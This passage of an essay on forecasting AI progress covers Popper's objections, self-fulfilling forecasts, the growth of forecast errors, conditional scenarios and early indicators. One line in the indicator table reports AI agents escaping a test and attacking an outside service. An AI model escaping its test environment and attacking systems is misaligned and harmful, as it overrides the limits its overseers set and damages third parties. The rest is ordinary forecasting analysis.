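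Mises Wire prefers a more direct objection, that Popper gets his result from a definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people don't know yet, nobody can have it now. A professor could just as well tell students that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know the answers they don't know. That reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the students can't answer. Mises Wire still expects unforeseen discoveries to shape history, but bases this on past evidence rather than logic. It adds that a person can know some things about the future without knowing all the important ones.

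Popper himself conceded that his argument leaves room for predicting "that certain developments will take place under certain conditions", and that it rules out prediction only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome. His argument therefore applies much more to the second premise, that agents will keep improving, than to the first, because an insurer can adopt an existing agent without anyone making a discovery.

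Popper's distinction between laws and trends is a stronger challenge. A scientific law holds everywhere, but a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, while human society is neither isolated nor repetitive. METR's time horizons follow a trend, and the conditions behind it include fast-growing budgets and the recent expansion of reinforcement learning. A forecaster who extends the trend to 2036 has to explain why those conditions will last or what will replace them.

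The best reply to Popper is that totals can be predictable even when details are not. Suppose a life insurer has 100,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of dying this year. It cannot predict who will die, but it can expect about 1,000 deaths, usually within about 30 either way. Progress in a technology is also the sum of many separate discoveries, and it can be steady even if nobody foresaw any of them.

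The insurer's estimate is accurate only because its customers mostly die independently of one another, and a pandemic would make it far less accurate. AI developers share more risks than the insurer's customers do in a normal year. They buy chips that rely on the same scarce memory, train models in similar ways and depend on many of the same investors. Progress in AI should therefore be less regular than annual deaths, though still more regular than individual discoveries.

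### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast of how far AI agents will spread can affect the outcome, because investors and lawmakers read it and may act on it. Sarma and colleagues give Moore's law as an example. It began as an observation that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling. The semiconductor industry then based its plans on it, and firms knew they would fall behind if they did not keep pace with it. Gordon Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

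Forecasts about AI may work the same way. A confident prediction attracts money and researchers, while a frightening one can lead governments to slow development, which would make the prediction less accurate. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives, so many of them may make the same mistake at once.

In principle, a forecaster can allow for how people react to the forecast. Suppose agents would do 40% of office work in 2036 if nobody expected it, but each percentage point in a widely believed forecast leads to laws that lower the result by half a point. If the forecast were 40%, the laws would lower the result to 20%. An accurate forecast would be about 27%, because the resulting laws would lower the result by about 13 points.

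In practice, nobody knows how strongly people will react to a forecast. When forecasts encourage investment, more than one may be self-fulfilling. If investors expect a boom, they may pay for the chips that make it possible, and if they expect a crash, they may cause one. This adds uncertainty mostly to forecasts that many investors or officials believe, since a survey that few people read will not change how many hospitals use agents.

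### Whether any past technology is a fair comparison

Forecasters who expect slow diffusion often compare AI with electricity, but Newman doubts that any past invention is comparable. When earlier machines took over one job, people moved to another that no machine could do yet. AI may become the first technology to adapt faster than people, in which case it would learn the new jobs before they could. Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay and criticise people who treat AI as "akin to a separate species".

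One of Newman's readers questioned whether AI is becoming more adaptable. The reader's father wanted to transcribe handwritten documents, but GPT-4o produced random letters and he couldn't teach it to do better. The later Gemini 3 did the job well enough to be useful. The reader suggests that, so far, when AI can't do a task, people mostly have to wait for a better model.

It is better to compare AI with earlier technologies one part of the process at a time than to reject every comparison as unfair. Rejecting them all would rule out evidence from technologies that spread quickly as well as from those that spread slowly, such as electricity. Office software is a reasonable guide to how long firms take to replace old systems, and medical devices are a reasonable guide to how long regulators take to approve new ones. Neither is much help in predicting what happens if AI automates AI research.

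Sarma and colleagues report a related objection: AGI may not be a single threshold. An AI that beats people in 80% of fields could be close to beating them in all fields or very far from doing so, depending on what the remaining 20% requires. They suggest tracking several capabilities separately.

### How forecast errors grow over ten years

Very different technologies can have similar tendencies to stray from their own trends. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, milk and beer. They treated the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with a trend, so it changes every year by the same average amount plus a random shock, and later shocks do not cancel earlier ones.

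Let σ be the typical size of the yearly shock, m the number of years of data, and τ the number of years ahead. The variance of the forecast error, which is the square of its standard error, is then

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the shocks still to come, which add σ² each year. The second comes from misjudging the trend. An average over m years has a variance of σ²/m, and because the forecaster repeats the same mistake for τ years, that variance grows by a factor of τ². With seven years of data, the result is:

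| Years ahead | From future shocks (σ²) | From misjudging the trend (σ²) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 1.07σ |
| 2 | 2 | 0.57 | 1.6σ |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.9σ |
| 10 | 10 | 14.3 | 4.9σ |

The ten-year standard error is almost five times the one-year error. Beyond seven years, the main source of error is uncertainty about the trend. More data would reduce the ten-year error only to 3.2σ, even if it revealed the trend perfectly.

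Farmer and Lafond tested this by making 6,391 forecasts as if from past dates, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, seemingly because a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next. Allowing for this with their estimates raises the ten-year figure from 4.9σ to about 6.5σ. Also allowing for the need to estimate σ from seven years of data raises it to about 8σ, though their formula is only approximate with so little data.

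For example, METR has about seven years of data, and its trend of one doubling every seven months gives 17 doublings in ten years. If the yearly shock (σ) is 0.8 doublings, roughly what Farmer and Lafond's data imply for a technology that improves this fast, the simple formula gives a standard error of 3.9 doublings. A range of two standard errors then runs from about 9 to 25 doublings. If the horizon is now 40 hours, it would grow to somewhere between 10 and 670,000 working years. With the wider standard error of 8σ, the low end falls to about four doublings, or roughly five months of work.

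This is only an illustration. Farmer and Lafond studied costs, not capabilities, and even the fastest technology in their data, DNA sequencing, improved more slowly than METR's horizon. They also left out 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power. Excluding them required hindsight, because a forecaster in the middle of a trend can't know whether it will last long enough to be included.

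The formula also assumes that the underlying trend never changes. If the horizon's growth rate halved after two years, the forecast would be too high by 0.86 doublings for each of the remaining eight years, or almost seven doublings in all. If the forecaster gives this a 25% chance and an equal speed-up another 25%, the standard error rises from 3.9 to 6.3 doublings. Such breaks do occur, and METR's own trend became much steeper after 2023. Farmer and Lafond saw several in their data but judged that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. The larger errors they measured already include the effect of ordinary breaks.

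### The same burden of proof for slow change

In this illustration, even the lowest estimate is a large increase. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that agents will be able to do much more in 2036 and still not know which jobs they will take over, which companies will sell them or what laws will govern them. Nor can a forecaster use the range to predict how far agents will spread, because adoption has a ceiling and faces different obstacles.

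A confident forecast of slow change needs as much support as one of fast change. Anyone making it has to explain why the trend of improvement in agents will break soon, or why the obstacles to their spread will last ten years. Uncertainty does not support such a forecast, because greater uncertainty makes both very small and very large changes more likely.

The slow spread of earlier technologies is also a trend in Popper's sense, not a law, so it may not continue where the obstacles are different. Kapoor and colleagues, who expect organisations to determine how fast agents spread, plan to study these obstacles at their new research group, STABL. If they find that agents help remove the obstacles, the forecast should change.

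Moll and Imas handle the burden better than most. They call the uncertainty "enormous", state the assumptions they doubt, and have bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. But the bet tests only the most extreme forecasts, because they would win it even if growth reached 14%, about three times their own baseline.

### Conditional forecasts and early indicators

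Popper thought that scientific predictions normally have the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Sarma and colleagues recommend much the same for AI. They want forecasters to say how the outcome depends on investment, strategy and diplomacy, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether a particular policy would change the odds.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, calculates what would follow for the American economy by 2030 from three different rates of AI improvement. It does not try to predict how fast AI will improve.

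| Change in AI | Growth or output | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | Adds less than half a point to annual growth | Unemployment rises by 0.1 points |
| Substantial | GDP rises by 8% | Employment in cognitive work falls by 4% |
| Extreme | Growth reaches 15% a year | Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed |

In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Conditional forecasts like this are easier to learn from than a single date. If AI reaches that level and economic growth stays at 3%, the economic model is wrong. If AI does much less, the extreme forecast remains untested, so it has not failed.

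Conditional forecasts also help identify which evidence would change a prediction most. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that agents will do a fifth of office work in 2036 if firms can stop checking most of that work, and a 20% chance if they can't. If the chance that firms can stop checking is 40%, the overall forecast is also 40%. Evidence that settled whether firms can stop checking would move the forecast to 70% or 20%, while another record score on a mathematics test might barely change it.

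Sarma and colleagues propose five kinds of indicator. The table compares their description from early 2026 with what had happened by the end of the year.

| Indicator | Early 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | AI well below experts on FrontierMath | 98% on its hardest tier |
| AI's part in AI research | People direct the research | Claude "led" over 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August |
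| Economic use | No effect visible in national statistics | 24.6% of American firms use AI, and few report changes in employment |
| Investment in computing | Largest training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on all its computing |
| Abilities that affect national security | Limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | OpenAI agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face |

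The economic row has changed the least and bears most directly on how far agents will spread. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power and investment the most robust signals, meaning the most consistent and independent, and specific dates and forecasts of economic impact the least robust. They do not claim that a robust signal predicts any particular date. Even years of growth in computing power may not show whether a hospital will trust an agent.

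They also suggest triggers for reconsidering a plan. For example, people who planned for slow progress should revise their assumptions if agents complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. Neither had happened by December 2026. From METR's figure of about one week, a three-week horizon at 50% success would arrive between roughly May and November 2027, depending on the growth rate.

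A government should respond to a dangerous ability as soon as a test demonstrates it, even if nobody sells the model. It can wait for measurable job losses before helping workers, but only if it has already prepared that help, since expanding unemployment insurance can take years of legislation.

Sarma and colleagues advise against tying an automatic response to any trigger. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, and none of these milestones changed policy dramatically. People disagree about what a milestone means even after AI reaches it, so a trigger is more useful as an agreed time to review the plan.
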